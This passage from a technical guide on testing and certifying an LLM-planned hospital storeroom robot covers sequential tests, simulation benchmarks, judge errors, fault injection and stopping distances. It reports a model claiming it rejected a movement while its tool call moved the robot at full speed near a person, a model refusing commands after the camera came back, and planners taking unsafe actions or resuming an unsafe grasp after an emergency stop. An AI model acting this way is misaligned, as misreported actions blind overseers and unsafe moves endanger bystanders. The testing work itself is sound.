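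With $\theta = 0.9$, reaching 95% takes about $0.75/r$ hours, a quarter of the usual requirement. At $10^{-6}$ an hour, this is still 747,000 hours, or 85 robot-years. With $\theta = 0.5$, it takes $2.9/r$ hours, so the prior evidence saves almost no testing. With $\theta = 0.95$, the claim needs no testing. The result can therefore depend heavily on the starting probability.

The method works better for the check than for the planner. An assessor might accept a 90% probability that 200 lines of verified code correctly enforce the drawer rule, but nobody could credibly assign even a 1% probability to a language model never producing a dangerous plan. A weaker prior, such as 90% confidence that the planner's rate of dangerous plans is below some modest limit, is easier to defend, but supporting a claim much stronger than that limit would still take a great deal of testing.

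Ladkin (2005) writes of claims of ultra-low dangerous-failure rates that nobody can demonstrate, "Best simply to give them up." This seems right for the storeroom planner. The developer can claim a rate of about one dangerous plan in 1,000 hours, demonstrate it in a few months, and rely on the certified stop, the drawer switches and the restricted skills for the rest of the risk reduction.

### Sequential tests and graded scores

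Developers also run tests to choose between planners, and newer statistical methods save many of these trials. With a fixed number of trials, each scored pass or fail, Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each version. Fewer trials are needed when both versions start from the same conditions. Abuelsamen estimates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, under typical assumptions about how often the two versions disagree.

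A sequential test lets the developer look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are convincing. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one called N-SCORE that also accepts graded scores, such as the share of subtasks completed. It starts with an evidence value of $X_0 = 1$. After each pair of trials, it updates the value using the old version's score $a_n$ and the new version's score $b_n$, both between 0 and 1:

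$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[\,1 + \xi\,(b_n - a_n)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier results. When $X$ reaches 20, the developer stops the test and concludes that the new version is better. If the new version is no better on average, $X$ does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every pair without raising the risk of a false result. Suppose a new storeroom prompt always completes 90% of the steps, the old one always completes 50%, and $\xi$ is 0.5. Then $X$ grows by 20% with each pair, and the test ends after 17 pairs.

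Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to existing results from a large study of robot manipulation. Graded scores cut the number of trials by about 70% in simulation and 45% on hardware, compared with running every planned trial. In one simulated fruit-sorting task, N-SCORE needed 18 trials per version with graded scores, while the best sequential test for pass-or-fail results needed 77. The method assumes independent trials under unchanging conditions. Simulated trials can further reduce the number of hardware trials if their results closely match real ones.

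None of this helps much when harm is rare. Suppose one planner produces one dangerous plan in 10,000 and another produces one in a million. Nearly every pair of trials gives two safe plans, so $X$ doesn't change. A pair in which only one plan is safe can at most double $X$, so the test needs at least five such pairs for $X$ to reach 20. Getting five takes about 50,000 pairs of trials on average.

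For a claim about one planner's rate, a sequential test takes as long as a fixed-length test if the planner produces no dangerous plans. A perfect planner is $e^{rT}$ times as likely to produce $T$ clean hours as a planner with rate $r$. Reaching the same threshold of 20 therefore takes $\ln 20 / r$ hours, which is again about $3/r$. However, a sequential test lets the developer reject a bad planner early. A planner that produces a dangerous plan every 500 hours will fail a test for a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour after about 500 hours on average.

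Graded scores can also favour the more dangerous planner, because they measure average progress. Suppose one prompt completes 95% of the steps on average but leaves a drawer open in one plan in 1,000, while another completes 90% and always closes the drawer. A test of average scores will correctly show that the first prompt completes more of the work. The developer should count dangerous plans separately and set a limit on them before comparing the scores.

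## Testing in simulation

Even a modest claim, such as one dangerous plan in 1,000 hours, takes about 3,000 failure-free hours to support. The developer should find the obvious faults first, and simulation lets her do so without endangering anyone. Simulation also produces pass rates that look like reliability figures, but these are much less trustworthy than the faults it finds.

### From operating conditions to scenarios

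Testing in simulation starts with the operating conditions, which are the places, tasks, people and circumstances for which the developer wants approval. The storeroom robot would work in one room during staffed hours, handling sealed supplies that are neither drugs nor urgent. The next step is to list what can vary within these conditions and pick a few values for each item.

| What varies | Values | Number |
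|---|---|---|
| Request | The most common types | 12 |
| Wording | Full sentence, abbreviation, misspelling, vague description, two requests at once | 5 |
| Stock | As recorded, item moved, item missing, label unreadable | 4 |
| Aisles | All open, one closed and marked on the map, one closed but not marked | 3 |
| Drawers | All shut, one left open | 2 |
| People | Nobody, one person, shift change | 3 |

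The combinations give 4,320 scenarios in total. Running each scenario five times to show variation between runs requires 21,600 plans, which takes 30 hours on one server at five seconds per plan.

An even grid like this is good for finding faults, but estimating the failure rate in use requires weighting the scenarios by how often they occur. A third of the scenarios have a closed aisle missing from the map, which might affect one real request in 200. If the planner fails in 6% of those scenarios and 0.1% of the others, its raw failure rate on the grid is about 2%, but the weighted rate is 0.13%.

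Scenarios are more informative in pairs. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for household robots, pairs each scene with a copy that differs only in the property that makes an action dangerous, such as whether a stove burner is hot. In the storeroom, drawer 2 might be shut in one scene and open in the other. A planner that refuses everything would pass the dangerous scene and fail the safe one, so testing both distinguishes a planner that recognises the hazard from one that is cautious in general.

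The developer should also inject faults at different layers. *Alpha* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm, did this in 75 matched pairs of episodes, with a language model planning in one episode of each pair and a fixed script in the other. The language model succeeded in 44% of its episodes and the script in 64%. In the 60 pairs with no fault or with physical faults, the two planners succeeded and failed in exactly the same episodes. The whole gap came from the 15 pairs with corrupted planner output, where the script always succeeded and the language model never did. *Alpha* concludes that the model had no reasoning deficit under physical faults. A simpler explanation is that the lower layers determined the outcome of those episodes whichever planner was in charge. For the storeroom, these results mean the developer should feed garbled plans to the program that converts text into skill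 calls.

After each round, someone judges the outcomes and traces every failure to the planner, the scene description, the plan check, a skill, the simulator or the judge. The developer corrects the fault and reruns all the scenarios, since a new sentence in the prompt can break requests that used to work. She should keep some scenarios out of this loop until the end, because after ten rounds of corrections the prompt will work better on the scenarios she has seen than in the storeroom.

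### Text scenes and simulated physics

The simulators that take the least compute have no geometry. In CAPSafe's simulator, a scene is a structured list of objects and their properties. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in a planning file, and a program checks for hazards before each action and again at the end. A text scene can easily represent properties that physics simulators often lack, such as "expired" or "wet".

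This kind of test is fairly realistic for the storeroom planner, which also receives text in the real storeroom. If the model, prompt and settings are the same, the test runs the real planner and simulates only the scene and the consequences of the plan. If the plan omits closing a drawer, that omission is a real planner error for that prompt.

A text scene can't show whether the camera would have read the label or the drawer would have jammed. That requires a simulator that produces images, contact forces and the passage of time. *OopsieVerse* (2026) also tracks damage to objects from impacts, liquids and heat. Simulating physics is slower, however: in one benchmark for robot arms, an episode took about 86 seconds. At that speed, the 21,600 storeroom runs would take three weeks on one machine instead of 30 hours. It makes sense to run every scenario as text and repeat in a physics simulator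 only those where perception or movement could change the outcome.

The test also has to use the interface that the robot will use, because a model's answers to text requests are a poor guide to what it will do when it controls a robot. Li and colleagues describe a simulation study in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests. The models refused 25% when they had to write robot programs, and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly.

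### Safety benchmarks for robot planners

Early benchmarks mostly tested refusal. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Planners at the time rejected only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. Current models do better on blatant cases. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six current models on four unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials.

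Refusing harmful requests matters little for a robot in a storeroom where nobody makes them. Newer benchmarks are more relevant there because they hide hazards in ordinary tasks. CAPSafe's plan-level tasks average 12 hazards each. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about single moments and longer sequences. RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks, and a person reviews every run for harm. *LEASH* (2026) used RoboRisk to test three gates around a planner. The first reviews the task, the second reviews each action, and the third reviews each opening of the gripper or pouring movement.

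| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (2024) | Refusing a hazardous instruction | At most 10% |
| CAPSafe | Finishing the task with no hazard during or after it | Gemini 3 Pro 78%, eight other models below 65% |
| EmbodiSafety | Getting the complete decision right | Claude Opus 5.5, the best model: 56% for single moments, 62% for sequences |
| RoboRisk, no gates | Causing no harm | GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11% of runs, the smaller GPT-6 Luna in 61% |
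| RoboRisk, with gates | Causing no harm | GPT-6 Astra 0%, GPT-6 Luna 13% |

These numbers measure different things, so an assessor can't rank the models across rows. "Unsafe" also covers a wide range of hazards. In a CAPSafe task to heat a slice of potato in a microwave, they include a metal spoon in the microwave, a dirty plate and a cupboard door left open afterwards. A plan that is safe but unfinished also fails. Gemini 3 Pro's 22% failure rate is therefore not its rate of dangerous plans. In the storeroom, the developer has to take her definition of a dangerous plan from the hazard analysis, where an open drawer at shin height counts as a hazard but a dusty box doesn't.

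CAPSafe's most useful finding is that recognising a hazard and planning around it are different abilities, so a planner that answers safety questions well may still fail to apply those answers late in a long task. When shown individual actions and their surroundings, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99% of the unsafe actions, though it also called 23% of the safe ones unsafe. It still failed about a fifth of the long tasks.

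The RoboRisk results support putting checks around the planner, with some reservations. Judging by the percentages, zero harm appears to mean no harm in 276 runs, which are too few to rule out a harm rate of about 1%. *LEASH* also acknowledges that the task gate performed clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation. Even with the gates in place, the weaker planner still caused harm in about one run in eight.

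### Adaptive stress testing

A grid contains only the difficulties its author thought of, in the combinations that were practical to run. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program to find failures. The program changes the planner's inputs, receives a reward when the planner's behaviour gets worse, and uses the rewards to choose what to change next.

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied this at the University of Illinois to language models driving a simulated car on a highway. They froze the scene at one moment and let the search program make up to nine kinds of change to the prompt. It could choose a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove any of four types of sensor reading, remove the worked examples, add noise, or shuffle the details. At least one sensor reading had to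 remain, which leaves

$$2 \times (2^4 - 1) \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 240$$

different prompt settings. For each setting it visited, the program asked the model for five decisions and calculated how undesirable they were. One measure was the entropy of the decisions,

$$H = -\eta \sum_a \frac{C_a}{N}\ln\frac{C_a}{N}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times the model chose action $a$ in $N$ samples, and $\eta$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. Five identical decisions give 0. With five possible actions, a three-to-two split gives 0.42. The reward for a change is the increase in this score.

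The researchers chose the changes using Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each sequence of changes as a branch. The search tries branches that have produced high rewards more often, but occasionally tries ones it has rarely explored. Testing every setting in 20 scenes would take 24,000 answers from the model, so the researchers also ran smaller searches that covered about a quarter of the settings.

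In the full searches, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, gave at least three different decisions out of five in about 60% of the settings. Qwen 3 with 8 billion did so in 24%. The smaller searches found nearly the same shares, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that they can replace the full ones. This is useful for estimating instability across the whole space from fewer settings. But a search that targeted unstable settings should have found a higher share of them than the whole space contains, and on this measure the smaller searches hardly did. The full searches also found more settings in which the model confidently switched to a different decision. These are probably more worrying than visible inconsistency, because a measure of uncertainty won't flag them.

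The models in the study are small and old by now, but newer models also show uneven sensitivity. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply when a small or moderate part of a map was hidden, while Gemini 3 Pro's held up and even improved at intermediate levels. Testing only a perfect scene description and a terrible one could miss the worst case in between. Because models differ in this way, results for one model don't carry over to its replacement.

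The storeroom developer has a better measure than entropy, because she can use her plan check to count dangerous plans. Suppose none of five plans leaves a drawer open. The search then removes the drawer states from the scene description, and two of the five plans now leave a drawer open, so the search earns a reward of 0.4. Shuffling the stock list as well doesn't change the count and earns no reward, so the search concentrates on the missing drawer states. She should subtract a penalty for unlikely changes, or the search will mostly report that the planner does badly when every sensor fails at once. Because the search deliberately seeks failures, its failure rate does not measure the rate in normal use.

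### When the judge is wrong

Most simulators use a short program to check whether each run passed, based on the positions of objects. These programs are wrong surprisingly often.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) became suspicious when shortcuts meant only to make robot-arm policies faster also seemed to make them more successful. In *Faster and Better?*, they audited seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin, but it knocked the bottle off the table, the bottle rolled into the target area, and the checker recorded a success. Another checker rejected shoes that were correctly on the mat because their toes pointed the wrong way, although the instruction didn't specify a direction. In one benchmark, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the checker tested whether it was off.

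The most dramatic correction raised the unmodified policy's success on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. The change in rank reflects only small differences, because all four methods rose from below 1% to between 52% and 54%. An assessor could have learned almost nothing about the robot from the original score of 0.4%.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited three benchmarks and found 40 defects that let failures pass. It concludes that success rates are inflated in one benchmark, partly inflated in the second and too low in the third. Some checkers read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, which is the same mistake as trusting a storeroom skill that reports "drawer closed". A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal much about planning. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang,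 Tan and colleagues (2026) came close to the best published scores on LIBERO, a popular set of robot-arm tasks, using a tiny model that couldn't read the instruction. The storeroom developer can run a similar test by giving her planner blank or swapped requests. If it still passes, the scenarios aren't testing whether it understood the nurse.

These audits concern arm movements, and nobody seems to have audited the planner safety benchmarks above. There is no obvious reason to expect their checkers to be better.

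Using a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) as the judge avoids writing a checker for each task, but introduces other errors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, most of them real. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts touch, no judge exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the image to the relevant area raised scores by about two percentage points.

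A judge like this can't measure rare failures. Suppose 1% of storeroom runs are dangerous and the judge is right 77% of the time about both safe and dangerous runs. It will flag

$$0.01 \times 0.77 + 0.99 \times 0.23 \approx 23.5\%$$

of the runs, and only about one flag in 30 will be genuine. It will also pass nearly a quarter of the dangerous runs.

Some judges are much more accurate on robots and settings like those in their training data. Li and colleagues mention one that reached 95% balanced accuracy under those conditions. They also describe an agent that calibrated its own success detector on 16 episodes. The detector then declared 699 successes, of which 91% were false. The developer therefore has to measure her judge's accuracy in her own storeroom, using runs whose outcomes people have established. She should also have people review a random sample of the runs that passed, which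 testers rarely look at. If the reviewers find no missed danger in a sample of 300, the share of bad passes is probably below 1%.

### When the simulator is wrong

Even a perfect judge is no help if the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. Chen and colleagues found a simulated hammer that weighed 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600. After they corrected the weights in that task, the unmodified policy's success rate fell from 79% to 27%. Part of the drop is probably because the policy had been trained with the light hammer. In another task, correcting the weight lowered the policy's success rate only from 40% to 38%, and further training with the correct weight raised it to 53%. Contact is hard to simulate even with correct weights. According to a study that Abuelsamen cites, every existing method of simulating it gives up some accuracy, robustness or speed.

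The simulator error most likely to affect a planner is in timing. Many simulators pause the world while the model is computing. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models steering a robot through simulated city streets, once with the world paused while the model computed and once with it running. It counted an episode as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, a slip or trip hazard, or a traffic violation.

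| Busiest streets | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still deciding. When the models reasoned for longer, collisions rose to 62 per episode. The model with the fewest collisions in the paused world no longer had the fewest when the world kept moving.

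The 40.7 figure is probably too pessimistic for a real street, where most people walk round a stationary robot. The models also had no separate protective stop, and their instructions differed slightly between the two conditions. Still, the storeroom developer should keep the simulated clock running during the five seconds her planner takes. If the robot has to replan after finding an empty shelf, it will stand in the aisle while porters try to get past, and a paused simulator would not show this. Tests with the hardware connected are needed to check whether the real computers keep to that timing.

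Direct comparisons between simulation and reality are scarce. Li and colleagues describe a system that rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation. Its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The success rates are fairly close, but the failure rate more than doubled, from 10% to 22.5%. In a study of robotic endoscopy, a controller that had looked promising in replays of recorded data completed none of 16 physical attempts.

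### Correcting simulated results with real trials

A developer who knows how far off her simulator is can correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this called SureSim. It runs many scenes in simulation, repeats a small random selection on the real robot, and uses the differences in results to correct the simulated average.

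Let $f_i$ be the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, both between 0 and 1. With $n$ scenes tested both ways and $N$ more tested only in simulation, the estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average over all scenes. The second, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error in the paired scenes.

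Suppose the storeroom robot fetches items in 1,000 simulated scenes and succeeds in 900. The developer sets up 50 of these scenes, chosen at random, in the real storeroom. The simulated robot succeeded in 47 of those 50 and the real one in 42. The simulator overstated the success rate by 5 in 50, or 10 percentage points, so SureSim's estimate is 90% − 10% = 80%. The real trials alone would have given 84%. SureSim's estimate is lower because the 50 scenes were slightly easier than average in simulation, with a success rate of 94% compared with 90% overall.

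Whether this saves any real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts *individual* scenes. The uncertainty from the real trials now comes from the spread of $Y - f$ instead of the spread of $Y$. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation $\rho$, the ratio of the two variances is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = 2(1-\rho)$$

so simulation helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

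Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that picked up toy food and other objects. They matched the camera positions, table and lighting, and averaged each simulated score over many slightly shifted starting positions to reduce noise.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
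| General-purpose policy, three positions | About −0.05 | None |

In the first case, with 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations soon stopped helping, because the 60 real results limited the precision of any estimate of the simulator's error. In the last case, the researchers had dropped the one difficult starting position. The robot did well from the other three, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A developer has to run some paired trials to find out which case she is in.

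SureSim is much less useful for dangerous plans than for task success. Suppose 300 paired runs contain no danger in either simulation or reality. The simulator might still miss a kind of failure that occurs in up to 1% of real runs, which for the storeroom would be one every five hours. A million more simulations wouldn't reduce that figure, because only real trials can reveal dangers that the simulator leaves out.

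### How much credit simulation deserves

An assessor should give a simulated failure full weight. The failure is a fault that the developer should correct, unless she can show that the judge or the simulator caused it. The credit given for a simulated pass should depend on how much of the test was real.

| Claim | Reasonable credit for simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The planner gives safe plans for these scene descriptions | High, if the model, prompt and settings are final and people have checked the judge |
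| Dangerous plans are rarer than a stated rate | Some, if the requests are a representative sample of real ones |
| The robot completes its tasks | Perhaps a quarter fewer real trials, if paired trials show a good correlation |
| The robot stops before it hits someone | None towards the PFHD, though simulation can help choose which cases to measure |
| A published benchmark score applies to this storeroom | Almost none, beyond helping to choose a model |

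Simulation could save the most time on the rate claim. The 3,000 hours behind "one dangerous plan in 1,000 hours" correspond to 60,000 plans. If the hospital has 60,000 genuine requests on record, about four months' worth, one server could replay them in 83 hours. With a judge that catches only 77% of dangerous plans, she would need about 78,000 requests. She would also need the original scene description for each request, including those from days when the stock database was wrong. If she fills the gaps with a tidy simulated storeroom, the replay leaves out the misperceptions that a planner and its check are most likely to share. The assessor should then count it only as evidence about plans made from correct information.

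## Testing with the real hardware connected

The developer can run a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the robot's real controllers to a simulated storeroom. This test shows whether the robot's own computers pass the planner's plans on in time, and what the motors do if a reply never comes. Replaying old requests on a server shows only which plans the planner generates.

### What is real and what is simulated

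Car makers test brake controllers by putting the real controller on a bench and connecting it to a simulator, which supplies the electrical signals that wheel-speed sensors would produce. The controller sends commands to the brakes, and the simulator calculates how the car would slow down and updates the signals, typically about every millisecond. The simulator has to run in real time because the controller does. Engineers can then disconnect a sensor at 130 km/h on simulated ice without endangering a driver. Aircraft makers build a larger rig, the "iron bird", which combines real flight computers, hydraulics and actuators with simulated flight. Teams usually test the software alone against the simulator first, so a failure that appears only on the rig probably comes from the hardware or its timing.

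The storeroom rig would include the real on-board computer, network, motor controllers and safety controller. The simulator would supply the shelves, stock and porters, and the wheels would turn on rollers. Laser reflections are hard to simulate, so the developer could feed artificial signals into the safety controller for most tests and use the real scanner with a dummy on a rail for the rest.

This setup can reveal faults that a server test misses. A stop message may queue behind camera images, or two computers' clocks may disagree, making an old scene description look current. The processor may slow down when it gets hot, and the supply voltage may dip when the motors start. But rollers can't reproduce a wet floor, so the developer still has to measure stopping distances with the loaded robot in the storeroom.

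Skipping the rig and going straight from simulation to a complete robot is risky. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose arm movements directly, without ready-made skills. In simulation it ranked above all 40 public robot policies on the benchmark, although it completed only 22% of tasks. On real robots it repeatedly chose unsafe actions and damaged equipment, so the researchers halted the trials before anyone was injured. A planner limited to eight skills can do less damage, but it can still mistime a skill it has chosen correctly.

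### Seven faults to inject

The times in this table are illustrative. In every test, the protective stop must also keep working within its specified time.

| Test | Fault injected | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing reply | Delay replies by 5, 30 and 120 s, or delete them | The robot waits clear of the aisle and asks a person after 30 s | No reply older than 30 s starts a skill |
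| Lost network | Disconnect for 1 s, 1 min and 10 min, once with a heavy box in the gripper | The robot finishes the current skill, keeps its grip and waits | Nothing falls, and no skill runs twice after reconnection |
| Plan arrives after the scene has changed | Close an aisle or move the item while the model is computing | The software compares the plan with the new scene and discards it | No skill starts from the old scene |
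| Malformed output | Cut the reply short, misspell a skill, omit an argument | The software rejects the whole plan | No motor command, and a person gets the request after three attempts |
| Overloaded computer | Fill the processor and memory while the robot is driving | Planning slows down and the robot waits | The stopping time is the same as without the load |
| Sensor dropout | Disconnect the arm camera, then the safety scanner | Without the camera, the grasp fails safely; without the scanner, the robot stops | No grasp uses an old image, and the base stops in time |
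| Stop in mid-plan | Demand a stop during each skill and during a model call | The robot stops and holds its load | The rest of the plan runs only after a new check |

The developer needs measurements from long sessions to choose realistic delays. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models safety rules and control of a humanoid's tools in sessions of 100 commands. Most of their results come from text-only tests. Three cloud models had median response times of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds when they received the full conversation history, and 5% of GPT-4o-mini's responses took at least 13 seconds. In an earlier run, the provider did not store the repeated parts of the prompt, and the median rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. Newer models will have different response times, but a ten-minute test could still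 miss this kind of slowdown.

Sometimes the model never gives a final reply. When the camera was off and a person was nearby, Gemini 2.5 Flash called "stop" hundreds of times without finishing its answer, and the robot became unresponsive. The researchers then limited the models to 20 tool calls per command. Gemini still reached the limit on 21 commands, all in two of its sessions. The storeroom robot needs a similar limit, enforced by a program outside the model.

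The sensor test should also include reconnection. In four of five sessions with the full history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands after the camera was reconnected, for up to eight commands in a row. In another logged case, it wrote that it had rejected a movement, but its tool call moved the robot at the full requested speed with a simulated person 60 cm away. The pass criteria should therefore depend on motor commands and measured movement, never on the planner's description of what it did.

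Some task failures count as passes in a safety test. In *Alpha*, the language model completed none of the episodes with corrupted output, but a format check replaced invalid plans with empty ones, so no malformed target reached the arm. The scripted planner succeeded every time because its plans never went through the corrupted text interface. The developer should also record the fault that the rig actually delivers. *Alpha* requested sensor delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, but all three settings produced a 0.5-second delay because the simulator had stored only that much history.

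Tests of a mid-plan stop have to include the restart. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) ran a planner on a real mobile robot with one arm. The planner chose a way of picking up a screwdriver that would have driven the arm into the table, and a person pressed the emergency stop. The planner waited correctly while the stop was active. After the stop was released, however, the robot went back to trying to pick up the screwdriver until the user asked for a power drill instead.

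The same planner checked for events only between skills. If the battery ran low during a long drive, the robot could keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. Lima and colleagues recommend skills that other software can cancel, with a monitor running alongside them. On the storeroom rig, the developer should inject events in the middle of the longest drive, where this kind of delay is easiest to find.

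### Replaying recorded planner outputs

Sampling, batching and other sources of variation make these tests hard to repeat. If the robot fails a test on Monday and passes it on Tuesday, the developer can't tell whether her correction worked or the planner produced a different plan. She can solve this by recording the planner's outputs and replaying them to the rest of the robot.

Each recording contains the prompt, the exact reply, the time the reply took, and the versions of the model and software. During a replay, a small program replaces the planner and returns the recorded reply after the recorded delay. The plan check, skills and controllers run as usual.

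The developer could need 149 runs with the live planner to see the glove plan that leaves a drawer open. Once she has recorded that plan, she can replay it to test the plan check after every software change. She can also edit the recording to create new faults, for example by delaying the reply or cutting it in half. The hardware's timing still varies, so she should replay each recording several times.

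A recording can't react to what happens on the rig. If a drawer that opened in the original run jams, the next recorded reply no longer fits the situation. The replay program should therefore compare each new prompt with the recorded one and end the test when they differ in a way that matters. Replay works best for planners that write a complete plan in advance, since a planner that issues one call at a time can diverge from the recording after any step. Replay doesn't show how often the planner produces dangerous plans, and a new model or prompt needs new recordings.

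### Small planners on board

Running the model on the robot frees planning from the network but puts more load on the on-board computer. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained three small planners and ran them on a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power computer for robots.

| Model size (parameters) | Median time per plan | Time for the slowest 10% | Average power | Plans that passed all formal checks |
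|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 18.3 s | At least 23.5 s | 17.9 W | 70.5% |
| 8 billion | 15.9 s | At least 20.0 s | 23.1 W | 74.0% |
| 14 billion | 22.0 s | At least 30.0 s | 26.4 W | 76.0% |

The power draw is modest, and at 20 requests an hour the 8-billion-parameter model would be busy for only about five minutes of it. However, a porter could walk 25 metres while the model generates one plan, so the test with a changed scene matters more for a small on-board planner than for a faster one. Sending rejected plans back to the model adds delay. With up to three attempts allowed, the 8-billion-parameter model needed 1.5 on average, or roughly 24 seconds, and three attempts would take about 48 seconds. These timings are for one request at a time, and the developer should measure them again with the cameras and navigation running on the same computer.

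Small models also need the malformed-output test. Before training, 98.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers had format errors, such as unreadable text or undefined actions. Training reduced this to 2.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, passed 26.5% and 31% of the problems. The comparison probably understates what the larger models can do, because they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

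Xu and colleagues then used two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model to stack blocks with a real arm, in 30 trials each. A formal check accepted 36 of the 60 plans, and the arm completed 27 of those. The other nine, a quarter of the accepted plans, failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or the stack went beyond its reach.

### The separation distance

A protective stop works only if the hazard ends before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared in November 2024, specifies how to calculate the necessary distance. The safety-equipment maker Pilz gives the formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

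$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking. $T$ is the time from the moment the sensor triggers until the hazard has ended. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor's boundary before it triggers, and $Z$ covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. With a stopping response of 0.5 seconds, the person can walk

$$1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8 \text{ m}$$

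before any allowances.

The storeroom robot is moving too. When the person's direction of approach is unknown, the new edition adds the distance that the hazard itself travels:

$$S_M = v_0 T - \tfrac{d}{2}\,t_m^2 + \tfrac{a}{2}\,t_c^2$$

Here $v_0$ is the robot's speed when the sensor triggers, $d$ its deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ its possible acceleration, and $t_c$ the response time of the safety controls. Suppose the robot is driving at its top speed of 1 m/s, so it can't accelerate further. The controls take 0.15 seconds to respond and braking takes 0.35 seconds. The robot then travels 0.15 m before it brakes and about 0.18 m while braking, which brings the total to about 1.13 m before allowances.

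If the stop signal had to pass through a language model that takes 3 seconds to reply, the person could walk another 4.8 m and the robot would drive another 3 m, bringing the total to about 8.9 m. Many storeroom aisles are shorter than that. Even the fastest model that Bajrami and colleagues measured, a small local one with a median reply time of 1.26 seconds, would add 2 m of walking.

The longest delay is also hard to establish for a language model. According to Pilz, engineers measure $T$ ten times and use the highest result. This is reasonable for brakes, whose stopping times vary little. But if 5% of a model's replies take more than 13 seconds, there is a 60% chance that ten measurements will include none of them. A fast reply could also be wrong and tell the robot to continue. The stopping path must therefore exclude the planner. The developer can confirm this on the rig by switching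 off the planner's computer and checking that the robot stops just as quickly.

The calculation also affects the storeroom's layout. If a porter can step out from behind a shelf 50 cm away, the robot in this example could pass the shelf at no more than about 0.34 m/s, assuming the same deceleration, and would have to go slower once the allowances are included. ISO 13855 does not cover running, so a nurse hurrying to an emergency could reach the robot sooner than calculated. If a standard for a particular type of machine sets different requirements, those take precedence.

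### Rules drafted by a model and applied by code

A language model can still help with the stopping function before the robot goes into use. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads ISO 13849-1 and drafts a formal rule, which engineers are supposed to verify. The resulting rule requires the distance between person and robot to be at least

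$$v_{max}\,T_{stop} + 1.5\,d_{brake}$$

where $v_{max}$ is the highest relative speed, $T_{stop}$ is the time from camera image to safety output, and $d_{brake}$ is the longest braking distance. During operation, conventional code applies the rule on two identical processors that work independently and monitor each other. The language model isn't involved.

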